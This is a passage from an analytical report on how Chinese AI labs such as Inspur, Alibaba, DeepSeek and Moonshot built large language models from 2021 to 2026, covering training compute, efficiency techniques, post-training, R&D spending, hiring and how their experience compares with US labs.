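or about 3,070 petaFLOP/s-days, 84% of GPT-3's total. This is still the best-documented Chinese run of 2021 at anything like that scale. But Yuan 1.0 received only 0.7 tokens per parameter, less than half of GPT-3's already low ratio.

Inspur had more text than it had the compute to train on. The team started with about 870 terabytes of web pages, books and other sources. The largest part came from Common Crawl, and discarding pages with little or no Chinese shrank it by almost 99%. The team also removed articles or paragraphs containing any of 9,759 sensitive terms, compared with 724 on Huawei's list. A classifier then filtered out advertisements and poor writing. Staff checked samples of what it had rejected as advertising and found that less than 2% was good text. This left 5 terabytes, more than four times as much as Huawei had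 for PanGu-α. At the ratio of bytes to tokens in Alibaba's M6 data, this would be nearly 2 trillion tokens, so the training run probably used only about a tenth of it.

Yuan 1.0's results are harder to judge. Yuan took first place on two Chinese leaderboards, but with versions that had only 13 billion parameters. The full-size model answered 30.6% of factual questions in one test exactly right, compared with 22.5% for Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 and 5.1% for PanGu-α. Wu and colleagues compared Yuan with GPT-3 only on compute and training loss. Yuan's loss was lower, 1.64 against 1.73, but this means little because loss depends on the language and on how the developers divide text into tokens.

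Yuan's scores also depended heavily on the testing method. When asked whether product reviews were positive or negative, it was right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 87% after the team added synonyms for the answers and corrected for the model's bias toward certain answers, dividing each answer's probability by its probability when no review was given. Examples in the prompt helped on most tasks, but on one with 118 categories they made the model's answers nearly random.

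In another test, people tried to tell Yuan's poems, stories, dialogues and news articles from human writing, and were right 49% of the time. The test was small, with 24 of the model's texts and 83 completed questionnaires, but it suggests that Yuan could write convincing short pieces. The team admits that the model started to repeat itself in texts of more than 1,000 characters.

Inspur offered access to Yuan 1.0 to people who applied and explained how they planned to use it. In March 2023 the US government put the company on the Entity List. Inspur published the weights of Yuan 2.0, with up to 102 billion parameters, in November 2023 and released an MoE model with 40 billion parameters in May 2024. Both were smaller than Yuan 1.0, which dates from 2021.

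### From M6 to Qwen

Alibaba started testing Qwen, then called Tongyi Qianwen, in April 2023, a few weeks after Baidu presented Ernie Bot. Alibaba published the weights of a 7-billion-parameter version in August, opened the chatbot to the public in September after the government approved it, and released a 72-billion-parameter model in December.

Several people from M6 also worked on Qwen. Lin Junyang, a lead author on all three M6 papers, became Qwen's technical lead. Born in 1993, he is one of the youngest people to have reached Alibaba's senior technical grade P10. An Yang and Jinze Bai, who had worked with him on M6-10T, co-wrote Qwen's technical reports. Jingren Zhou, another M6 author, is now Alibaba's chief AI architect.

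Alibaba's researchers brought their own experience to the first Qwen models but took the basic design from Llama, which the US company Meta had published earlier in 2023. The models were dense, like Llama, and did not continue the design of M6.

The amount of training changed the most. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models of April 2025 on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, 200 times as many tokens as Inspur used for Yuan 1.0. The table compares the largest open-weight Qwen3 model with the 2021 models, using the estimates above and the compute rule.

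| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLUG (April 2021) | 27 billion | 27 billion | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.12 |
| M6-10T (October 2021) | 10 trillion | at most about 80 billion | 5.5 × 10^21 | 0.02 |
| Yuan 1.0 (October 2021) | 245 billion | 245 billion | 2.7 × 10^23 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 (April 2025) | 235 billion | 22 billion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 15 |

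The Qwen3 model has about a fortieth of M6-10T's parameters but took more than 800 times as much compute.

Qwen has a strong position among open-weight models partly because Alibaba offers it in many sizes, often under licences with few restrictions. Developers have published more than 200,000 variants of it on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. In November 2025, Singapore's national AI programme announced that it would base its model for South-East Asian languages on Qwen instead of Llama. Huawei was also accused of copying Qwen. Qwen's popularity is better evidence of its usefulness than of its peak ability, because many of the variants are small and Alibaba kept several of its best models closed, including Qwen3-Max, which has over a trillion parameters.

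Lin left Alibaba in March 2026, shortly after the release of Qwen3.5. He was the third senior figure to leave that year, and some observers worried that the company would move away from research and open models. Alibaba said it would continue to release models openly and put its AI work into a new unit under its chief executive, Eddie Wu. Lin founded a start-up in Shanghai with money from investors including Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat.

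The team continued to release models without him. Alibaba presented Qwen3.8-Max in July 2026 and published its weights on 12 August. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active. Among open-weight models, only Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked higher at that point in the comparison by Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests. The open version of Qwen3.8-Max cannot take images as input, and companies with more than 50 million dollars in annual revenue from offering models need a separate licence. Qwen4-Max, which also handles images and video, followed on 16 November. Two weeks later, it was still unclear under what licence, if any, Alibaba would release it.

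### Why Alibaba got further

Experience with large training runs does not explain the difference. By the end of 2021, Inspur had completed a run that used about seven times as much compute as Alibaba's PLUG. If one run on the scale of GPT-3 gave a developer a lasting advantage, Inspur should have been ahead of Alibaba.

Alibaba had stronger commercial reasons than Inspur to keep developing models. It rents out computing power through Alibaba Cloud, so a developer who adopts a free Qwen model may become a paying customer. It can also use Qwen in its own shopping and travel services, which it began connecting to the Qwen app in January 2026. The app had 234 million users by May. Inspur sells servers and can do so no matter whose models run on them. Yuan 1.0 helped show that its machines could handle a model of its size, but Inspur had less reason to pay for ever larger successors.

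Baidu also had a cloud business and hundreds of millions of users but still lost its lead, so these advantages were not enough. Alibaba released its weights almost two years before Baidu did. It also kept a core of the M6 team together for about five years, though Yuan 1.0's lead author also stayed at Inspur to work on Yuan 2.0. The most likely explanation is that Alibaba had both an experienced team and a business that justified spending far more on training. The Qwen3 model in the table took about 18 times as much compute as Yuan 1.0, and it was one of several that Alibaba trained that year.

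## DeepSeek and Moonshot: companies founded in 2023

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were founded in 2023, two years after Huawei, Inspur, Baidu and Alibaba announced their very large models. Both now train models that compete with the best in China. Their speed in catching up suggests that a Chinese lab did not need its own experience from 2021 to build good models later, though a new company can hire experienced people and inherit equipment. The two companies started with quite different resources.

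### High-Flyer's clusters

DeepSeek came out of High-Flyer, an algorithmic trading fund in Hangzhou that Liang Wenfeng co-founded. High-Flyer began using neural networks for trading in 2016 and later built its own computing clusters for them. The first, finished in 2020, had about 1,100 graphics chips. In 2021 it started a second, which cost around a billion yuan and had about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The US export controls of October 2022 would have blocked the purchase of those A100s.

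This was a very large machine for the time. At 30% of full speed, 10,000 A100s could have repeated GPT-3's training in about four days. The Tsinghua team that trained GLM-130B in 2022 had about a thirteenth as many A100s. However, High-Flyer published no language model in 2021 or 2022.

In April 2023 High-Flyer announced plans for a separate organisation for general AI research, which became the company DeepSeek that July. In November DeepSeek released DeepSeek LLM, a dense model with 67 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens. The compute rule gives a training total of 8.0 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2.6 times GPT-3's and more than any Chinese training run of 2021 with a known total. The model's design largely followed Meta's Llama.

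### What made V3 cheap

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains how the engineers saved memory and computation.

One technique compresses the model's attention memory. A model generates each token using all the earlier ones. In every layer, it stores two kinds of numbers for each earlier token: keys, which it uses to calculate how relevant the token is, and values, which hold the information it takes from the token. In long texts, these numbers fill up the chips' memory. V3 instead stores one list of 576 numbers per token in each layer, from which it can reconstruct the keys and values. An ordinary design of the same dimensions would store 32,768 numbers, 57 times as many. The compression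 mainly makes the model cheaper to run.

DeepSeek also divided most layers of V3 into 256 small experts, of which each token uses 8, and one shared expert that processes every token. The shared expert can learn patterns common to all tokens, so the others can specialise.

If too many tokens go to the same experts, the chips holding those experts slow down the rest. The usual remedy is a penalty for uneven loads, which Alibaba's M6 team had found slightly harmful. DeepSeek's engineers instead added a correction to each expert's score. After every training step, they lowered it for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. The correction affects which experts process a token but not how much weight their outputs get.

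Small experts create a lot of traffic between chips, and the H800, which Nvidia made for China, was a version of the H100 with slower connections to comply with the first export controls. Moving data took about as long as calculating, so the engineers sent each token to at most four servers and had the chips process one portion of text while the data for another was in transit. By their account, nearly all of the data transfer then took place during calculation.

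The third technique was 8-bit arithmetic. Numbers with 8 bits take up half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones, and the chips can in theory multiply them twice as fast. But 8 bits can represent only 256 values. If one number in a list is very large, the scale has to cover it, and many small numbers get rounded to zero. DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale, so an extreme value would reduce the precision of only its own group. A group was either 128 of the numbers passed between layers or a block of 128 by 128 parameters.

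The engineers also found that the chips rounded running totals so coarsely that errors reached nearly 2% in one test. They moved the totals to more precise circuits after every 128 terms and kept sensitive parts of the model, such as attention and the router, in 16 or 32 bits. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit arithmetic.

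DeepSeek never had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model during V3's pretraining. The Tsinghua group had much more trouble training GLM-130B. DeepSeek had already used the compressed memory and the small experts in V2, released in May 2024.

### What the 5.6 million dollars leave out

Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, extending the model to longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2.788 million by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour to get a cost of $5.576 million.

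The compute rule gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

about ten times GPT-3's total. Dividing this by the pretraining time gives around 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, roughly a third of an H800's full speed in 16-bit arithmetic. GLM-130B had reached almost the same share on older chips. The low cost is therefore due less to unusually busy chips than to the small number of active parameters. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times as much computation for the same text, though it would probably also have been better.

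The published cost of 5.6 million dollars covers only the final run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* notes that it excludes earlier research and experiments with designs, methods and data. Building V3 from scratch for that amount would require already knowing what DeepSeek learned from those experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the price of buying a cluster. In post-training, V3 learned partly from the answers of an early R1 model, and the 5,000 chip-hours do not seem to include training that model.

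### How R1 learned to reason

In September 2024 OpenAI presented o1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, but did not publish the method. Four months later, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 with a paper describing how it had trained the model. R1 has the same size and design as V3.

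DeepSeek began with an experimental version, R1-Zero. It took V3 after pretraining and trained it as follows:

1. The model gets a question whose answer a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known solution or a programming task with tests.
2. It writes a group of different attempts, each with its reasoning first and the answer at the end.
3. The program rewards attempts that reach the right answer and keep to the required format. It does not judge the reasoning.
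4. Each attempt gets a score relative to the rest of its group: advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.
5. The training algorithm shifts the parameters so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those in the others less likely.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a question and only one is right. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right attempt an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all four are right, every advantage is zero, so the question doesn't change the model. Older methods trained a second large model to estimate how good an attempt was. Comparing attempts within a group makes that model unnecessary.

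On AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to more than 70% without any worked examples in post-training. As training went on, its reasoning grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. But its text was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 first on a few thousand readable examples, then repeated the reinforcement learning and added training on ordinary tasks such as writing.

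R1 is better evidence of DeepSeek's own ability than V3's use of a known general design. The team knew from OpenAI's o1 that the approach worked, but had to work out how to do it. It is less clear whether the model's starting point owed something to OpenAI. DeepSeek has said that it did not intentionally use synthetic data generated by OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. This leaves open whether the web pages it collected included such text.

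### V4 and the move to Huawei chips

DeepSeek previewed V4 on 24 April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). That works out to about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, three times as much as V3.

V4 compresses the attention memory further by merging the entries of neighbouring tokens. Some layers use only the most relevant merged entries, while others compress more heavily and use all of them. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token and 10% as much attention memory as its predecessor, V3.2. In post-training, DeepSeek used R1's reinforcement learning method to train separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and programming, and then had a single model learn from all of them. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro's reasoning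 was about three to six months behind the best US models.

DeepSeek upgraded V4-Pro on 13 August (China Daily, *China's DeepSeek upgrades its V4 Pro model*, 2026). The model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, rose from 149.1 to 155.3, according to *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026). V4.1-Flash, released on 10 September, scored 154.9. It has 552 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active when it reads and 16 billion when it writes. DeepSeek (2026) considered it good enough to replace V4-Pro for all users until a V4.1-Pro was ready.

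It is uncertain how much of this work ran on Huawei chips. Huawei said its chips were used in some of V4's training, The Straits Times reported. DeepSeek made the narrower claim that it had tested one of V4's efficiency techniques on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to Qu in *China’s DeepSeek Launches Long-Awaited AI Model*. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training of the V4 models on Huawei hardware, but pretraining is much more demanding. In June, Feng (2026) wrote in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chips ran models well but struggled with training.

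The evidence for running models on Huawei chips is much better. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published its code for serving V4.1-Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950DT, along with measurements from real use. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, compared with 205 on an unnamed competing chip, according to Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*. Each Huawei chip brought in about 37% as much revenue per hour as the competing chip. 聯合新聞網's *陸算力助攻AI獲利爆發 德銀估推理API毛利率高達80%* identifies the competitor as Nvidia's Blackwell and cites Deutsche Bank's view that large pretraining runs still depend on foreign chips.

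DeepSeek has a practical reason to put up with slower chips. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) argues that DeepSeek cannot buy all the computing power it needs, while Huawei has no leading AI lab of its own to prove that its chips work. DeepSeek also plans to train future models on Chinese chips, according to a report by The Information summarised in 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026).

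### Yang Zhilin before Moonshot

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, had worked on language models for years. He studied under Tang Jie at Tsinghua University, then did his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh from 2015 to 2019, during which he also did research at Google and Facebook. In 2019 he was a lead author of two influential papers. Transformer-XL let a model carry information from one passage of text to the next, so it could use a longer context. XLNet learned to predict the words of a sentence in varying orders and beat Google's BERT, then the standard model for language understanding, on 20 tasks.

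In 2016, while still a student, Yang co-founded Recurrent AI, which makes software for analysing sales and customer service conversations. Ding and Xiao list the start-up among PanGu-α's developers. Huawei did name Recurrent AI as a partner when it presented its Pangu language model on 25 April 2021, but the PanGu-α paper, published a day later, does not credit the start-up or list Yang as an author. So the company had some part in Huawei's Pangu project, but there is no good evidence that Yang helped to train the 207-billion-parameter model.

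His part in Tsinghua's work on WuDaoCorpora and FastMoE is better documented. Moonshot therefore started with a founder who had first-hand knowledge of both US research and the Chinese projects of 2021.

### From Kimi K2 to K3.1 Pro

Moonshot opened its chatbot Kimi to the public in late 2023 and at first kept its models closed. In July 2025 it released the weights of Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek*. Training it took about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP by the compute rule, slightly less than V3. Its design is close to V3's, with the same compressed attention memory but more experts.

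Moonshot's main contribution was to the optimizer, the rule for updating a model's parameters at each training step. AdamW had long been the standard optimizer, but US researchers proposed an alternative, Muon, in 2024. Moonshot adapted Muon for large models, but attention scores sometimes grew too large during training, a problem the GLM-130B team had also had. Moonshot's version, MuonClip, scales back the parameters that produce these scores. The company reported that K2's training ran without incident. DeepSeek later adopted Muon for V4 and cited Moonshot's work on it.

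K2 Thinking, a reasoning version, followed in November 2025. Moonshot said it could use tools such as web search 200 to 300 times in a row without human help. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*, CNBC cited one unnamed source who put the training cost at 4.6 million dollars. That is plausible if it covers only the final run, since K2's pretraining would come to about 4.8 million dollars at V3's cost per operation. The figure would then exclude research and experiments, as DeepSeek's does.

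Moonshot released K2.5 in January 2026, K2.6 in April and K3 on 16 July, according to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026). K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. It was second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a test of office work by Artificial Analysis, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Moonshot charged 15 dollars per million tokens of output, more than four times DeepSeek's April price for V4-Pro, so K3, unlike R1, was not a cheap substitute for US models.

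Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026. The company described it as an upgrade of K3 that used much more computing power in post-training, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Moonshot reported a score of 65.7%, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In Moonshot's own test of difficult factual questions, the share of false statements fell from 23.4% to 8.3%, according to IT之家's *Kimi K3.1 Pro 正式发布*. Moonshot selected and published these results itself.

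### Young companies, experienced people

By 2026, Chinese companies that had trained large models in 2021 had no visible advantage over DeepSeek and Moonshot. On the Epoch index, *Reasoning is topologically simple* lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 157.4, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 at 155.6, DeepSeek's upgraded V4-Pro at 155.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max at 155.1. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot needed unusually large training runs.

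| Model | Released | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | November 2023 | 67 billion | 2 trillion | 8.0 × 10^23 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 31 |

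Huawei's Pangu Ultra of 2025 took about 35 times GPT-3's compute, more than any of these.

DeepSeek is the stronger case against the need for early experience. It had no public record of large language models in 2021, and more than half of its researchers, by one count, had never studied or worked outside China. But High-Flyer's engineers had run thousands of chips for years, and they wrote DeepSeek's training software themselves. Some staff also brought experience from elsewhere, such as Luo Fuli, one of V3's authors, who had worked on language models at Alibaba. DeepSeek had not trained a large language model of its own, but it made up for that within about a year and a half by training several in quick succession. This suggests that a lab with good engineers, published methods and plenty of chips can acquire the relevant experience quickly, not that it can do without it.

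Moonshot is much weaker evidence, because its founding date is a poor guide to what its founder knew. Transformer-XL, which Yang co-wrote, appeared in January 2019, more than four years before he started the company. For DeepSeek the difference is about three years, counting from High-Flyer's first cluster, but that experience was with hardware, not language models. Dating a lab's experience from its founding therefore understates the experience of both companies, especially Moonshot.

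Yang's head start did not obviously make Moonshot faster. DeepSeek released V3 17 months after its founding, while Moonshot took 28 months to release K2, which used about the same amount of compute. Moonshot may have trained comparable models earlier without publishing them. Unlike DeepSeek, it had no parent company with 10,000 chips, which probably mattered more than the founders' publications in 2019.

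This section covers DeepSeek and Moonshot because they did well. China had dozens of new AI companies in 2023, and several gave up on the largest models. One of them, 01.AI, founded that year by former Google China head Kai-Fu Lee, had stopped training very large models by early 2025. The success of DeepSeek and Moonshot shows that a new company could overcome a late start, but not that most could.

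## Whether Chinese labs have experience comparable to that of US labs

DeepSeek and Moonshot built competitive models without having done a large training run in 2021. This bears on the second step of the argument for fast diffusion, which is that the early runs gave Chinese organisations experience comparable to that of US labs. Such experience may not have helped the companies that had it much if newcomers could do without it, but it may still be essential if the newcomers got it in other ways.

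### An early start and later standing

The table shows each developer's first language model with more than 100 billion parameters. If that was an MoE model and a dense one followed by the end of 2022, the table shows both. The LaMDA figure is the total compute that Google reported in its paper on the model, 3.55 × 10^23 FLOP. Applying the compute rule to the token count that Hoffmann and colleagues list gave a much lower estimate, 0.4 times GPT-3's total.

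| Developer | First model above 100 billion parameters | Compute relative to GPT-3 | Chips | Open to the public by the end of 2022? | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3, May 2020 | 1 | Nvidia V100 | Yes | Frontier lab |
| Google | Switch Transformer, January 2021 (MoE); LaMDA, 2021 | Not estimated; 1.1 | Google's own | LaMDA in a limited trial | Frontier lab |
| Anthropic | Sizes not published | Unknown | Unknown | No | Frontier lab |
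| Huawei and partners | PanGu-α, April 2021 | 0.16, or 1.25 to 1.6 | Ascend 910 | Only a 13-billion version | More important for chips than for models |
| Alibaba | M6-T, May 2021 (MoE) | About 0.02 | Nvidia V100 | No | Leading group in China |
| Tsinghua, BAAI and Zhipu | Wu Dao 2.0, June 2021 (MoE); GLM-130B, August 2022 | Unknown; 0.99 | Sunway supercomputer; Nvidia A100 | GLM-130B, on application | Leading group in China (Zhipu) |
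| Inspur | Yuan 1.0, October 2021 | 0.84 | Graphics chips, maker not named | On application | Mainly a server maker |
| Baidu | ERNIE 3.0 Titan, December 2021 | Unknown | Nvidia V100, Ascend 910 | ERNIE models on Baidu's platform | Lost its lead in China |
| DeepSeek | V2, May 2024 (MoE) | About 3 | Nvidia H800 | Not yet founded | Leading group in China |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, July 2025 (MoE), its first of known size | 9 | Nvidia H800 | Not yet founded | Leading group in China |

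The leading group is the four Chinese developers whose models scored within about two and a half points of one another on the Epoch Capabilities Index in 2026. Two of them had announced very large models by 2022, and the other two did not yet exist. Among the five early Chinese developers, how much compute they used at the time does not predict their later standing either. Inspur used nearly as much compute as was used for GPT-3 and then fell behind, while Alibaba used about a fiftieth of GPT-3's total for M6-T and is now in the leading group.

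Seven Chinese developers are far too few for this to show that an early start was no advantage. If the starting date made no difference, the chance that both latecomers would be among four leaders drawn at random from the seven would be (4/7) × (3/6), or about 29%. The table also leaves out the 2023 start-ups that gave up on large models, and including them would make a late start look worse.

The US rows don't help much. OpenAI and Google started early and still lead, but Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI staff, had described no model larger than 52 billion parameters before 2023. Its founders had gained experience before starting the company, as Yang Zhilin had before founding Moonshot. Comparing the kinds of experience developers had is more useful, because a lab can have a lot of one kind and almost none of another.

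### Running clusters and preparing data

By 2022, Huawei, Inspur and the Tsinghua group had each trained a single model on hundreds or thousands of chips. DeepSeek later trained V3 on 2,048 chips without a serious setback. Chinese labs' experience at this scale is probably as good as that of US labs.

The largest US clusters are now far bigger. Blablová and Rahman (2025) point out in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Huawei's publicly disclosed runs used several thousand chips, compared with hundreds of thousands for frontier training. Larger clusters are harder to run partly because more chips fail. If one chip in 10,000 fails each day, a cluster of 2,000 has a failure every five days on average, and a cluster of 200,000 has 20 a day. Engineers can restart a run by hand on the smaller cluster but need an automatic system on the larger one.

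The Chinese delivery company Meituan has claimed a much larger run on Chinese hardware, training a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 chips. Tech Buzz China, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, leaves open whether this is technically plausible.

Chinese engineers have also had to learn to work with Huawei's chips, which US labs can ignore. Huawei introduced CANN, the software for programming its chips, in 2019, twelve years after Nvidia introduced its equivalent, CUDA. Developers often complain that CANN is unstable and poorly documented, and Huawei has sent teams of engineers to help Baidu, Tencent and others move their code. Most labs have avoided the problem when they could. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware.

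Chinese teams were not obviously behind US teams in preparing data even in 2021. BAAI's WuDaoCorpora contained 2.3 terabytes of cleaned Chinese text and 300 gigabytes of English, according to Ding and Xiao, and Huawei and Inspur had built filters like OpenAI's. Today Alibaba and DeepSeek train on more than 30 trillion tokens. The quality of this data is harder to judge because developers in both countries now publish little about their data.

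### Post-training and serving users

The Chinese models of 2021 were furthest behind in post-training. In January 2022, a few weeks after Baidu presented Titan, OpenAI made InstructGPT the standard model for its paying customers. It had trained GPT-3 further in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings.
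3. The first model wrote new answers and the second one scored them. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring answers more likely.

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. For the largest version, the first and third training steps took about 65 petaFLOP/s-days, less than 2% of GPT-3's pretraining. A shortage of chips therefore can't explain why Chinese developers didn't train models this way. ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, applied the same method to conversations.

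By the end of 2022, none of the Chinese teams described above had reported training a large model on human rankings. The closest they came was Titan's few user settings and the small share of instruction data in GLM-130B's pretraining. A Chinese developer could match GPT-3's pretraining in 2022, as the Tsinghua group did, and still be far from producing a model like ChatGPT.

OpenAI's lead in post-training was connected to its experience with users. Users had typed most of the prompts for InstructGPT into OpenAI's own test page. Chinese labs had few such users. In January 2023, Ding and Xiao could apply to use four Chinese models or platforms, and two of these, Yuan 1.0 and GLM-130B, screened applicants. Baidu and Alibaba had served hundreds of millions of people with search and shopping, but that taught them little about what people ask a chatbot.

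The gap in experience has narrowed the most. Baidu and Zhipu presented chatbots within four months of ChatGPT's release. DeepSeek published its own method for training a model to reason in January 2025, and Zhipu improved GLM-5.3 entirely through post-training, though it is uncertain how much of Chinese labs' progress depends on the outputs of US models. Alibaba's Qwen app had 234 million users by May 2026, compared with around a billion for OpenAI's products. Chinese labs earn much less from their users, and this revenue funds further research. The six leading Chinese AI firms together have about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

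### Running many experiments

A lab also learns from experiments that never become products. An early example is the 400 training runs DeepMind did for its Chinchilla study. Chinese teams had done some experiments of this kind by 2022. Huawei tested its text filters on small models, and Alibaba compared ways of routing tokens to experts. But none of them published anything on the scale of DeepMind's study. Baidu's Silicon Valley lab had come closest with its 2017 scaling study.

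Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu, had to disclose what they spent on computing for research and development (R&D) when they listed their shares in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared these amounts with the cost of the final training runs that produced released models. They estimated this cost from the number of operations in each run, an assumed rent of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, and the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the run probably achieved. Because companies pay for computing months before a release, Denain and Wu matched each year's spending to models released over a year that began one quarter later. The figures for OpenAI come from an earlier estimate for 2024.

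OpenAI spent about $5 billion, of which 9.6% went to final runs. Zhipu spent 12.3% of its $216 million on final runs, and MiniMax spent 22.6% of its $141 million. That left about $4.5 billion for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models at OpenAI, $189 million at Zhipu and $109 million at MiniMax. OpenAI therefore spent about 18 times as much as Zhipu on final runs and 24 times as much on everything else. It spent about 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs and 41 times as much on everything else.

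The difference between the two ratios is uncertain. A single MiniMax video model accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated training costs, and without it MiniMax's share would be close to OpenAI's. Zhipu's figure excludes the hardware it owns. Chips also do less useful work per dollar in experiments than in final runs, because failed jobs and waiting leave them idle. None of this comes close to explaining a factor of more than 20. The two start-ups' experience is least comparable to OpenAI's in experiments, and comparing only published models would hide this. Alibaba and ByteDance are much richer, but no similar figures exist for them.

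### Whom the labs hire

*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covers openings at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba. For technical jobs, these companies asked for an average of 1.6 years of previous work experience, compared with 5.5 years at US labs.

Much of this difference comes from graduate recruitment. The study counts jobs aimed at students as requiring zero years of experience, and these make up nearly a fifth of the engineering openings. Among postings that state a number of years, the Chinese average rises to 3.4, still well below the American one. The Chinese government presses universities to arrange jobs for their graduates. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company hires for ability rather than experience.

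The postings describe the people a lab wants to hire, not those it already has, so they don't show that Chinese teams are inexperienced. A lab can only hire many beginners if it has experienced people to teach them or believes that beginners can learn the work quickly. DeepSeek's success is some evidence that they can. But the figures could also reflect a shortage, since few people anywhere have spent five years training large language models, and US labs employ many of them.

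The postings also give clues about hardware. ByteDance wanted engineers to speed up its models with Nvidia's CUDA, and separately wanted people who know Huawei's Ascend chips and chips from Cambricon, another Chinese maker. Wu and colleagues guess that Chinese labs often use Chinese chips to run models but rarely to pretrain large ones. DeepSeek advertised a job at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, while Moonshot wanted someone to combine rented computers with its own. Both companies are therefore starting to gain experience building and operating data centres, experience that only the big Chinese technology companies had before.

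### How fast training compute grew

How fast training runs grow matters if experience with small runs doesn't fully prepare a team for larger ones. Epoch AI found that the training compute of the leading Chinese language models has grown by a factor of 2.9 a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8 for models from elsewhere.

Epoch's researchers counted a model as Chinese if at least one of its developers had its headquarters in China. They selected from their database each model that, when released, was among the ten largest Chinese or ten largest non-Chinese models by training compute. They then kept only language models and models that combine language with images or sound, which left 49 Chinese models and 60 others. For each group, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute over time, so that the slope gives the yearly growth factor, and allowed the line to bend once if this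 improved the fit enough. Only the Chinese line bends, in October 2021.

Two labs that start with equal compute and grow at these rates for three years end up at 24 and 111 times their starting level. The ratio between them is

(4.8 / 2.9)^3 ≈ 4.5.

At its own rate of growth, the slower lab would need another 17 months to catch up to the faster one's current level. But the result depends on the method. Using only the largest model at each point gives growth factors of 3.1 and 4.2, and a ratio of 2.5 after three years. Another way of fitting the lines gives 3.5 and 4.3, and a ratio of 1.9. Chinese training compute grew more slowly in every version, but the gap after three years could be from about a factor of two to more than four.

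The data end in January 2025, and Epoch's researchers had to guess the compute of 11 important models, including GPT-4o, from their test scores. The trend since then is less clear. DeepSeek's V4-Pro used about three times as much compute as V3, which came out 16 months earlier, so compute per model at this one company grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) judges that the gap in training compute has widened, though not dramatically, and that the gap in total computing power has probably not changed much.

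### Who has the chips

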